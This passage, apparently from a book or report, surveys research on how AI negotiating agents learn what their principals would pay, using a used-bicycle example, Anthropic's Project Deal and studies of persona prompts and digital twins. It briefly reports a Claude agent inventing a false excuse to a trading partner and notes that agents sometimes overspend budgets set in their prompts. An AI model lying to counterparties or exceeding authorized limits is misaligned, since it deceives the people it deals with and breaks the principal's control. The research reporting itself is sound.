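The form must record the limit with a date and a description of the bicycle, because the limit will change if the principal's alternatives do. It should also have separate fields for the limit and the target, to avoid the kind of ambiguity in Li and Shi's used-car example.

An explicit limit works less well when a deal has several terms. Suppose the principal would pay $60 for the bicycle alone, $10 more if it came with a lock, and $5 more for delivery. Their limit for all three is $75, but an agent that never spends more than $60 would refuse the package at $66, and the principal would lose a $9 surplus. A separate limit for each term doesn't solve this, because a good result on one term can make up for a poor result on another.

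Adding up the values of the individual terms can also give the wrong total. New tires might be worth $15 and a year of free repairs $12, but the two together only $20, because new tires need fewer repairs. With five terms and four options for each, there are 1,024 possible deals. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* points out that explaining all the dependencies between terms in advance would be too much work for a user, and that many would concern deals the other side would never accept.

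The agent could ask for comparisons instead. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes value queries, which ask for a number, from comparison queries, which ask which of two deals is better. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2023), in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, argue that people find comparisons easier than assigning a weight to each term. Their method first asks whether the user would rather have the best result on one term or on another, with everything else at its worst. It then adds a third term to the side the user rejected and asks again, and so on. Each answer rules out half of the possible weights, so four questions about five terms leave a sixteenth of them.

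This method assumes that the value of a deal is a weighted sum of its terms, which isn't true of the tires and repairs. Comparisons between deals also can't reveal the principal's limit. A principal who prefers a $66 package to a $58 bicycle might accept either deal, or neither. To find out, the agent has to ask whether they would rather take a particular deal or walk away.

For a purchase like this, the agent could ask for a limit on the bicycle alone and a dollar value for each of the few extras sellers are likely to offer. It could then buy the package with the lock and delivery at $66 without asking, since that is well below the estimated limit of $75. At $74, a small error in any of the three numbers could change the decision, so it should check with the principal first.

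## Giving a language model a description or examples of the principal

A designer can also tell a language model about the principal and have it bargain as the principal would, without estimating the principal's limit. Researchers call this persona conditioning. The information goes into the prompt (the text the model reads before it acts), and the model itself doesn't change. Persona conditioning is quick to set up and can use evidence that an IRL algorithm would ignore, such as the wording of an old message.

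For the bicycle buyer, the prompt might contain:

- personality traits, such as "assertive" or "a bit impatient"
- instructions, such as "open low, but stay polite"
- records of the three purchases, or the transcript of an interview
- a written profile, such as the friend's remark that this person drives a hard bargain except with people they know.

The traits in a description usually come from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The prompts in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) describe an agreeable negotiator as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic" and a disagreeable one as "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". These descriptions are too general to help an agent decide whether to accept a particular price, such as $62 for a bicycle.

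### How the model fills the gaps

A language model answers even when the prompt contains too little information. Suppose a seller makes a final offer of $62, and the prompt describes the buyer only as a hard bargainer. The model has to accept or refuse, so it relies on what it learned in training about how hard bargainers behave, and on the tendencies it acquired when its developers turned it into an assistant.

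*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers a language model gives without personal information to a prior, and the personal information to evidence that should shift it. In Bayesian IRL, the designer chooses the prior and can inspect it, but a language model's prior comes from its training, and the designer can find out what it is only by testing the model.

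Persona conditioning is also harder to check than an estimated limit. Each end of the $54–$66 interval comes from a particular negotiation, and since $62 falls inside it, the designer can see that the records don't show whether the principal would pay that price. A persona-conditioned agent buys or refuses without indicating that uncertainty. The designer can ask it for the principal's limit, but its answer may be overconfident, and it may not bargain consistently with that answer.

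### Manner and preference in Project Deal

An agent can copy how its principal talks without knowing which deals the principal wants. Project Deal, a market where agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings, produced examples of this.

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's answers went into their agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted ads and haggled with each other on Slack without consulting their principals. In the market whose results counted, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

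An employee called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent used the voice Rowan wanted, tipping its hat and gazing at the sunset in its messages. But in an ad seeking a bicycle, it also disclosed that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would have kept private. Another agent was selling a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair and asked for about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

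Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but someone who has a snowboard will usually pay much less for a second one. A short interview about what people like can easily miss this.

One Claude agent made up an excuse for a slow reply, saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that it was playing a person chatting online and had lost sight of its role as an agent. A made-up price limit would be harder to spot than this excuse.

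Some participants asked for an aggressive negotiator and others for a friendly one. Asking for an aggressive one made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or for how much. Items from sellers who did so sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gap shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Their items were also 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for an aggressive negotiator paid 56 cents more, but these differences could easily be chance too.

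This doesn't prove that such instructions are useless, because people chose their own instructions and 69 people are too few to reveal a small effect. Judging from Anthropic's p-value, aggressive instructions could have saved buyers about $3 per item or cost them about $4, in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic also points out that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

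The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. One seller's agent sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

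The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could be due to chance. Principals don't see the deal a better agent would have made, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that their agent is good.

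### Personality prompts and real personalities

Personality prompts can change the outcome of a negotiation. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models seven personas in a buying and selling game, and found differences in the final price, the rate of agreement and the amount of conflict.

These changes help a principal only if they match how people with that personality behave. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this with an angry dispute over a jersey ordered online. In 248 conversations, pairs of people argued over a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The researchers then had pairs of AI agents argue the same dispute, with personality profiles drawn from the range found in people. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

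People who scored high on neuroticism accepted offers less often, and none of the models reproduced this. No trait predicted how good a result people got, but agreeable agents got worse results in all three models. If the same is true when buying a bicycle, a prompt that accurately describes the principal as agreeable could make the agent give away more than the principal would. These models are no longer current, though, and behavior in an angry dispute may differ from behavior in a friendly haggle.

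A designer can't check a persona just by asking the model about itself, because an agent that describes itself as cautious might still hold out for $54. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), personas changed how models described themselves, but the new descriptions were generally no better at predicting what the models did in a separate session.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, are more hopeful about personality prompts. They propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance separately, for example at 50 out of 100 each. People find it hard to be very warm and very assertive at once, but an agent could be friendly to a seller and still hold firm on the price. Such an agent would suit a principal who wants a good deal without embarrassing themselves in front of a colleague.

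Vaccaro and Curhan caution that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. Their paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. Even if the settings work as intended, they control only how the agent behaves, so it still needs information about what the principal would pay.

### Learning an attitude to risk from past choices

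A principal's past choices show their preferences more directly than adjectives do. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models learn from such choices. They simulated customers whose preferences they knew exactly, showed a model some of a customer's choices, and asked it to recommend choices in 25 new problems.

In each problem, the customer divides $100 between two assets. Only one will pay out, each is equally likely to be the one, and both pay the same amount per unit. Spending everything on the cheaper asset therefore gives the highest average return, while a cautious customer buys some of both.

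Two numbers describe each customer. One is relative risk aversion, r. The other, β, is disappointment aversion, which the economist Faruk Gul introduced to describe people who give extra weight to results that fall short of their expectations. For two equally likely outcomes, the value of the gamble is

U = [1/(2 + β)] × u(better outcome) + [1 − 1/(2 + β)] × u(worse outcome)

If β is 0, each outcome has a weight of 50%. If β is 0.5, the better outcome has a weight of 40% and the worse one 60%, so a coin toss for $6 or nothing is worth $2.40 to someone who would otherwise be risk neutral and value it at $3. A negative β gives more weight to the better outcome.

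Disappointment aversion could matter in haggling too. A buyer might pay $57 for a bicycle because they would hate to lose one they were counting on, even if they value every dollar equally. Suppose their limit is $60 and they see a 60% chance of getting the bicycle for $54. A risk-neutral buyer would hold out for $54, but by Gul's general formula, a buyer with a β of 0.5 would be indifferent between holding out and paying $57.

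Kim and colleagues used histories of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 choices. With no history, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest average return, as if the customer were risk neutral. With one choice, it could copy the customer's purchase without accounting for the prices that explained it. One customer had spent almost everything on asset A when A cost $1.94 a unit and asset B cost $6.77. GPT-5 then recommended spending nearly everything on A even when A was the more expensive asset, which is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less.

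Given five choices from a typical customer (r = 0.45 and β = 0.1), GPT-5 made recommendations that differed from the ideal ones by less than 5% on average. Adding another 120 choices did not improve them. The table compares how longer histories affect the models and three standard statistical methods.

| Method | Effect of seeing 125 choices instead of 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Little change for most customers |
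| Gemini 2.5 | Errors often grew, but fell for the most disappointment-averse customers |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Errors fell for most customers |
| Statistical methods | Errors fell for nearly all customers |

GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion (β). Even after 125 choices, its recommendations for the typical customer implied a β of about zero. The statistical methods generally recovered β from the same choices, so the choices contained enough information to estimate it.

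The table shows how much each method improved with more data, and methods with high initial errors had more room to improve. It doesn't show which method was most accurate with five choices, though that matters more to an agent with three records. The task was also easier than learning from haggling, because the simulated customers never made mistakes and because the exact way someone divides $100 reveals more about their attitude to risk than a refusal of $57 does. A refusal also depends on what the person believed about the seller.

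Smaller models did worse with less consistent examples. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) showed models up to 40 choices between pairs of lotteries. The choices came from a formula for a particular attitude to risk, with some random variation. Seeing these examples did not improve the models' predictions of further choices.

Describing an attitude in the prompt had a large but crude effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. On a 13-question test of risk tolerance, it scored about 26 without a persona, 42 with an aggressive prompt and 15 with a cautious one. The prompts pushed its risk tolerance up or down, but a particular principal may fall anywhere between those two scores.

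Wang and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training. With the better of their two methods, the models matched the target attitude to risk in about 85% to 98% of new choices. But the researchers generated the training examples from a formula for that attitude, so a designer would already need to know the principal's attitude to risk or have many examples of their choices.

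### The model's own attitude to risk

If the prompt doesn't specify the principal's attitude to risk, the agent may act on the model's default. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the newest models were close to risk neutral, and GPT-5 behaved that way when it had no customer history. But Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that all twelve models they tested were risk averse. These models were given the average return and standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary) of several investment portfolios, and chose one by answering with a single letter.

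The strength of this aversion varied nearly fourfold between models. According to Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the least cautious model would trade a portfolio with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% for one with a standard deviation of 20% if the average return rose to about 6%. The most cautious model would need about 9%.

The studies may disagree because they used different models and tasks, and Buchanan and Foster's models had no chance to reason before answering. Either way, a principal can't assume what the agent's default will be, and it could change when the provider updates the model. Models' choices also depend on how a question presents the options. Six of the seven models with publicly available weights tended to choose the first of two identical portfolios. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse changed how strongly models preferred one of the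 original two.

A few facts about the principal may not correct the default. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave two OpenAI models the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had taken lottery surveys, and asked the models to predict their choices. The table shows the average r implied by the real choices and by the predicted ones.

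| City | Real people | GPT-4o's predictions | o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in all four cities, and o1-mini did so in three. The predicted distributions of risk attitudes also varied less in shape from city to city than the real ones did.

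Errors of this size would change how an agent haggles. If a buyer's limit is $60 and their r is 0.42, the real average in Sydney, the agent should refuse $57 and hold out for $54 if it is at least 67% confident of getting it. If the agent thinks the buyer's r is 1.39, it will pay $57 unless it is certain that the seller will come down.

### Digital twins of real people

In this research, a digital twin is a language model prompted with detailed information about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Twins usually get far more information about the person than a bargaining agent does, so they are a good test of what persona conditioning can achieve.

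Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They created a "twin" of each person by putting all of that person's answers in a prompt for GPT-4.1, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions. The table compares the twins' average results across the measured outcomes with those of simpler alternatives.

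| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins capture which people give higher answers than others.

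The twins were hardly more accurate with the 500 answers than with the 14 demographic facts. Their answers were closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the real people, which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. The twins also varied less than the people did in 154 of 164 outcomes. An agent with these faults would treat an unusually thrifty young engineer much like any other young engineer.

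The extra information improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but an agent needs the actual limit. Suppose two buyers have limits of $50 and $60, and their agents guess $60 and $70. The guesses rank the buyers correctly, but either agent could overspend by up to $10.

The twins also tended to be better informed and more trusting than the people they represented, and less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education. They did worse on questions where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. This could be a problem in haggling, where people may care about a few dollars but not want to seem stingy.

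More advanced models didn't solve these problems. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that training a language model to be a useful assistant consistently makes its behavior less like people's. It also found that adding information about a participant didn't improve predictions of that participant's choices.

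Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers gave a language model each full transcript to simulate that person. They scored each simulation by dividing its accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 66%, it scores 0.83. The interview-based simulations averaged 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for simulations that had only demographic information. On economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the interview-based simulations averaged 0.66.

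In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Their best twins were 79% accurate, and their highest correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the American study by Peng and colleagues. One likely reason is that they tested their twins on other questions from the same survey, while Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies. A person's answers about their job and household probably predict their other answers on those subjects better than they predict how the person would haggle.

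Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that a person's raw answers worked better than a written summary of them, so the bicycle buyer's agent might do better with the original messages than with the friend's description. But Peng and colleagues found little difference between raw answers and summaries.

### Keeping prices out of the persona

A designer can use the persona for tone and make decisions about price separately. The bicycle buyer's old messages could show the agent how the buyer greets sellers and how blunt they are, with the prices removed so that the agent doesn't mistake $54 for a limit. A calculation based on the feasible set and the principal's answers to questions would determine which offers to accept. Ordinary software would still need to enforce the result, because agents sometimes exceed a budget stated in their prompt.

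None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and removing the numbers might not be enough. A message such as "that's really as high as I can go" could still lead the agent to treat a bluff as a firm limit.

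## Overgeneralization: how far a lesson should carry

However an agent learns from its principal's records, it will have to act in situations that match none of them. It overgeneralizes when it applies a lesson from the records to a situation where the lesson doesn't hold for the principal, even if the lesson was true of the situation it came from. For example, the bicycle buyer paid a colleague's asking price for a lamp without haggling. An agent would overgeneralize if it therefore paid a stranger's asking price for a bicycle.

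Noise can lead to the same bad decision for a different reason. If the principal walked away from $66 only because they had slept badly, the ceiling the agent infers is wrong even for that bicycle. More records help with noise, because the effects of bad nights average out, but they don't help with overgeneralization if the deals are all alike. Records of a hundred lamps bought from colleagues would only make the agent more confident in the wrong rule for strangers.

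An agent also isn't overgeneralizing when it stays uncertain because the evidence is incomplete. The records show only that the limit for a bicycle is between $54 and $66, so an agent that treats every price in that range as a possible limit has made no mistake.

An agent can also fail to use a lesson that does apply. If it ignores the $66 walk-away because the next bicycle is blue, it may pay $70. Every purchase differs from earlier ones in some way, so an agent that waited for an exact match would never use what it had learned.

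### Where lessons stop holding

Price limits don't carry over well between goods. The $66 ceiling came from an ordinary used bicycle, and the same person might pay $400 for an electric one. Expressing limits as a share of the market price helps, but someone who buys bicycles at 70% of the market price may pay full price for a mattress.

The risk a person will take also depends on the stakes, as Holt and Laury found when they raised the prizes. A principal who risked losing a bicycle to save about 5% of the price may not risk losing an apartment to save 5% of the rent.

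People also treat different counterparties differently, and the counterparty may now be software. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how people played five economic games with an AI and with a person. In all five, their choices lowered payoffs more when the partner was an AI. A principal's messages to human sellers may therefore be a poor guide to how the principal would deal with a seller's agent. Sellers may also be less generous to the principal's agent than they were to the principal.

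A principal's views on tactics can change over time, as their outside option can. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had interacted with an artificial agent sometimes changed their minds dramatically about which negotiating tactics they endorsed. A principal who approved of bluffing in March might not approve in June, after seeing an agent do it.

A lesson from buying can fail badly in selling. "Refuse anything above $60" protects a buyer, but an agent selling the principal's old bicycle by that rule would turn down the best offers. Reversing the rule to "refuse anything below $60" doesn't fix the problem, because the seller's limit depends on what keeping the bicycle is worth to the principal, which the purchases don't show.

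Finally, an agent can mistake a tactic for a limit, for example by assuming the $54 the principal insisted on was the most they would pay.

### What the lamp could mean

The lamp differs from the bicycles in the type of item, the price and the seller, so the agent can't tell which difference led the principal to pay without haggling. Each explanation implies a different rule for later purchases.

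| Why the principal paid the full $20 | A stranger asks $20 for a kettle | A colleague asks $55 for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| They are generous to colleagues | Haggle | Pay |
| They don't care about small sums | Pay | Haggle |
| The lamp was a bargain | Depends on the kettle | Depends on the bicycle |

The first bicycle negotiation is slight evidence that the principal cares about small sums. They risked that deal to save $3, and they could probably have saved about as much on the lamp. But they opened at $45, so they may have started haggling in the hope of saving much more. Once the conversation was under way, sending another message took little effort.

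A record of either purchase in the table would help to distinguish generosity from indifference, but more records of lamps bought from colleagues would not. A question would also help, such as "You paid your colleague the full $20 for the lamp. Would you have haggled with a stranger?"

### When people want an agent to act differently from them

Even a perfect prediction of what the principal would do might be the wrong guide, because people may want a delegate to behave differently than they would themselves. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared people who bargained directly with people who programmed a simple agent to bargain for them.

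Three of the four experiments used the ultimatum game and a variant called the impunity game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even after a refusal. The players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. In the fourth experiment, people sold phones to a stubborn buyer.

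| Experiment | Result measured | Acting directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a division (197 people) | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Receiving an offer of 2 or 3 tickets (198 people) | Accepted | 62% | 39% |
| The same, with new participants (300 people) | Accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Selling phones (96 people) | Reached a deal | 44% | 23% |

When people acted through an agent, they made more generous offers and were less forgiving of bad offers they received. De Melo and colleagues interpret both as a greater concern for fairness.

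The phone negotiation is the closest to haggling. Sellers bargained over price, warranty and financing for up to 760 points, against a scripted buyer that never offered more than 140. People who used an agent trained it by saying how they would respond to three sample offers in each round. Their last demands averaged 484 points, compared with 307 for people who negotiated directly. This firmness hurt them, because sellers who made no deal got no lottery tickets.

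In the third experiment, some participants had no agent but decided in advance which offers they would accept. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same share as people with agents. Planning ahead therefore seems to change people's behavior more than the software does. If so, a principal may enter a stricter limit on a form than they would keep to with a seller waiting for an answer.

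*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch), an earlier report on what appears to be the first experiment, also measured how cooperative each person was. Cooperative people offered more tickets overall than the others (8.01 against 5.41), but there was no clear sign that using an agent affected the two groups differently.

Other research points the opposite way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting them. When they only set the machine a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12–16% were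 honest. De Melo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people made their agents more demanding than they were themselves, and others that found no difference.

The direction of the change evidently depends on the task and on how people instruct the agent. Asking a principal to choose between "get the lowest price" and "be fair" might therefore produce a more ruthless agent than asking which tactics the agent may use.

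A person's traits may not predict what their agent will do either. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) compared people who negotiated with each other to people who wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. The instruction writers' gender and personality helped explain how their agents fared, although the agents weren't told about either. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

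### Teaching an agent changes the lesson

People may also act differently when they know software is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to proposed divisions of $10. Those who believed their answers would train an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the two groups responded to offers of $4 to $6 in much the same way. In a second experiment, people training an AI refused more low offers even when only others would face it.

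*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have. But they sacrificed little to do so. Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

Suppose the bicycle buyer conducts a few negotiations just to train the agent. They might walk away from a rude seller's $58 offer to make a point, even though they would normally accept it. An agent that treated this as a refused final offer would conclude that the buyer's limit is below $58. The old message threads don't have this problem, because the buyer wrote them before there was an agent to teach.

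### Conduct or instruction?

If the principal's conduct and instructions conflict, the agent has to decide which to follow. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested both as ways of conveying an attitude to risk. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the choices and another the instructions, and each copy predicted what the person would choose in 13 new problems.

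The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote in the same setting worked about as well as the choices, so people's instructions did worse largely because they were badly written. Choices conveyed more for about half of the participants, and instructions for about a quarter. People were barely better than chance at picking which would work better for them.

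Models also differ in how they handle conflicts between the two kinds of information. When each kind pointed to a different lottery, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions.

These results favor conduct only if the agent's job is to do what the principal would do. Ellis and Huang scored the agents against people's own later choices, so the experiment couldn't show whether people wanted their agents to act differently from how they act themselves. It also had no counterparty whom an agent could offend or treat fairly.

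The best approach is probably to follow a clear instruction on how the agent should behave, even if the principal behaves differently. The instruction is about the agent, while the records are about the principal. Someone who pays colleagues in full because haggling face to face is awkward may be glad to have an agent do it. Or they may not, since the colleague will know whose agent it is. (The people in de Melo's experiments were anonymous, so they had no such worry.)

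Records are more useful in situations the instructions don't cover, and for checking the instructions, which an agent can also overgeneralize. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. If past bookings show that the traveler always pays to avoid long layovers, the agent should ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

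### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a statistical method for deciding how far to generalize from one observation. It combines what an agent has seen of one person with what is typical of people in general, and gives more weight to whichever is more informative.

Suppose people pay 90% of the market price on average for used goods. Each person's own average differs from this, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. The percentage a given person pays also varies from one good to another, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The agent sees its principal buy one item at 70% of the market price and has to predict what they will pay for a different item.

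The weight on the principal's own record after n purchases of different goods is

w = 10² / (10² + 15²/n)

For one purchase, w is 100/325, or about 31%. The agent should therefore move its estimate 31% of the way from 90% to 70%, to about 84%. Most of the 20-point difference probably came from the particular good, because prices vary more between goods than between people.

The estimate is still very uncertain. The principal's own average has a remaining standard deviation of about 8.3 points, and the new good adds its own 15, for a combined √(8.3² + 15²), or about 17 points. For a desk with a market price of $200, the agent would expect to pay about $168, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between $133 and $202.

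| Purchases seen, averaging 70% | Weight on the principal's record | Estimate for a new good | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 18 points |
| 1 | 31% | 84% | 17 points |
| 3 | 57% | 79% | 16 points |
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 16 points |

An agent that copied the first purchase would predict 70% for the desk. Across many people and goods, copying one purchase has a typical error of about 21 points, compared with 18 for ignoring the purchase and 17 for partial pooling. Under these assumptions, an agent would do better to ignore a single purchase than to copy it. If the new item were another bicycle, the agent should give the first purchase more weight, because the 15 points describe differences between goods.

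The method needs records from other buyers to calculate the averages and standard deviations. With enough records, an agent could also estimate how much less people haggle with colleagues and use that estimate as its starting point for the lamp. These percentages describe prices paid, which are at or below a buyer's limit, so the 84% is useful for setting a target but shouldn't serve as a limit.

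### Why language models apply too much

A language model with a memory of its user tends to use what it remembers, relevant or not. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends fast tracks when a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. In the paper's tests, people correctly set aside an irrelevant preference 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 12% of the time. When the models wrote full answers, they rarely left out a relevant preference.

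*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines where models go wrong in using stored preferences. The study used 690 requests with 3,557 stored preferences, 2,569 of which did not belong in the answer. Four open-weight models labeled each preference "apply" or "suppress", wrote an answer, or labeled the preferences and then wrote an answer.

The models were much better at identifying unsuitable preferences than at leaving them out of their answers. On one of the three test sets, Gemma 4 31B labeled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly when it only had to label them. When it only wrote answers, the unsuitable preferences leaked into them heavily, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Having to write an answer also changed the labels. Ministral 3 8B labeled 84% of the unsuitable preferences correctly when that was its only task,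 but 19% when it had to write an answer afterward.

To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned toward applying a preference:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Just telling a model that it would have to write a personalized answer raised this score by an average of 0.3 to 5.2, depending on the model and test set. A rise of 3 multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 20. Telling the model to write a fixed phrase instead had little effect or lowered the score. The models became more likely to apply preferences of both kinds, suitable and unsuitable, but the scores still separated the two about as well as before.

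This suggests subtracting the average rise from every score before the model chooses a label. Jang and colleagues estimated the rise from a fifth of the requests and tested the correction on the rest. On the first test set, Ministral 3 8B's correct suppressions went up from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%. The correction also made models miss some preferences that applied. On another test set, the larger Ministral 3 14B applied 84% of the suitable preferences, down from 89%, while leakage into its answers fell only from 5.05 to 4.72.

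Subtracting a number requires access to the model's internal scores, which companies often don't provide. Jang and colleagues' other correction works with any model. The model labels the preferences in a separate call and then receives its own labels along with the request. This cut Gemma's leakage from 9.44 to 1.06 on the first test set. It helped much less where earlier conversations only implied the preferences, as old negotiations do, cutting leakage from 6.77 to 4.93.

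A separate call may not be enough, since the models Feng and colleagues tested made mistakes even when they only had to classify preferences. Those models were mostly older, though, and chose between three labels instead of two. Longer reasoning didn't help in Jang and colleagues' tests. Neither group tested decisions about price, but the separate call would be easy to add to a negotiating agent. The agent could decide whether the lamp example applies to a stranger's bicycle before writing to the seller.

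Feng and colleagues propose having the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. Their method fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they collected from a large commercial assistant. By the same reasoning, a principal who says "get me a good price" probably doesn't want the agent to pay the asking price, whatever they did about the lamp.

### The opposite failure

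Models also fail to apply lessons that do carry over. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 fictional users, each with ten preferences that emerged in conversation and three more that could be inferred from those ten. For example, a user who prefers eco-friendly beauty products might also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. All seven models tested did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new topic.

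Results improved when an added sentence reminded the model to consider the user's past preferences. With the reminder, several models did better on the new topics than they had on the original topics without it. GPT-5 and its smaller version also improved, but not by that much.

These results are compatible with the bias toward applying preferences, because a model can overuse a stated preference and still fail to infer an unstated one. But the reminder could make overgeneralization worse, and Guo and colleagues didn't test it on preferences that the model should have ignored. The inferred preferences were also a language model's predictions of what the users would want. A real person might buy eco-friendly shampoo for their skin and not care what is in the floor cleaner.

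An agent that applies lessons more readily will miss fewer that hold but misapply more that don't. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a colleague asks $50 for a chair, and the agent could haggle the price down to $44. If the principal would pay $18 to avoid haggling with a colleague, haggling leaves them $12 worse off. If they don't mind haggling, paying the full price wastes $6. The agent should therefore pay in full if 12p > 6(1 − p), where p is the chance that the lesson from the lamp applies, which is true whenever p is above 1/3.

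### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a colleague now offers the principal a bicycle for $62. An agent that has noted "doesn't haggle with colleagues" might pay the full price, which is $2 more than the principal's limit.

A better note would record the scope of the lesson: "Paid a colleague's asking price of $20 for a lamp; reason unknown." Adding this detail takes almost no effort, and it lets the agent see that it has no record of buying anything expensive from a colleague. But the note doesn't settle what the agent should do, and an agent that reads it too narrowly will never use it.

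Partial pooling would give the agent a reasonable first guess about how people bargain with colleagues. It can't show whether this principal is generous or just indifferent to small sums, and the guess will be poor for a principal who differs from most people until the agent has seen more of their purchases.

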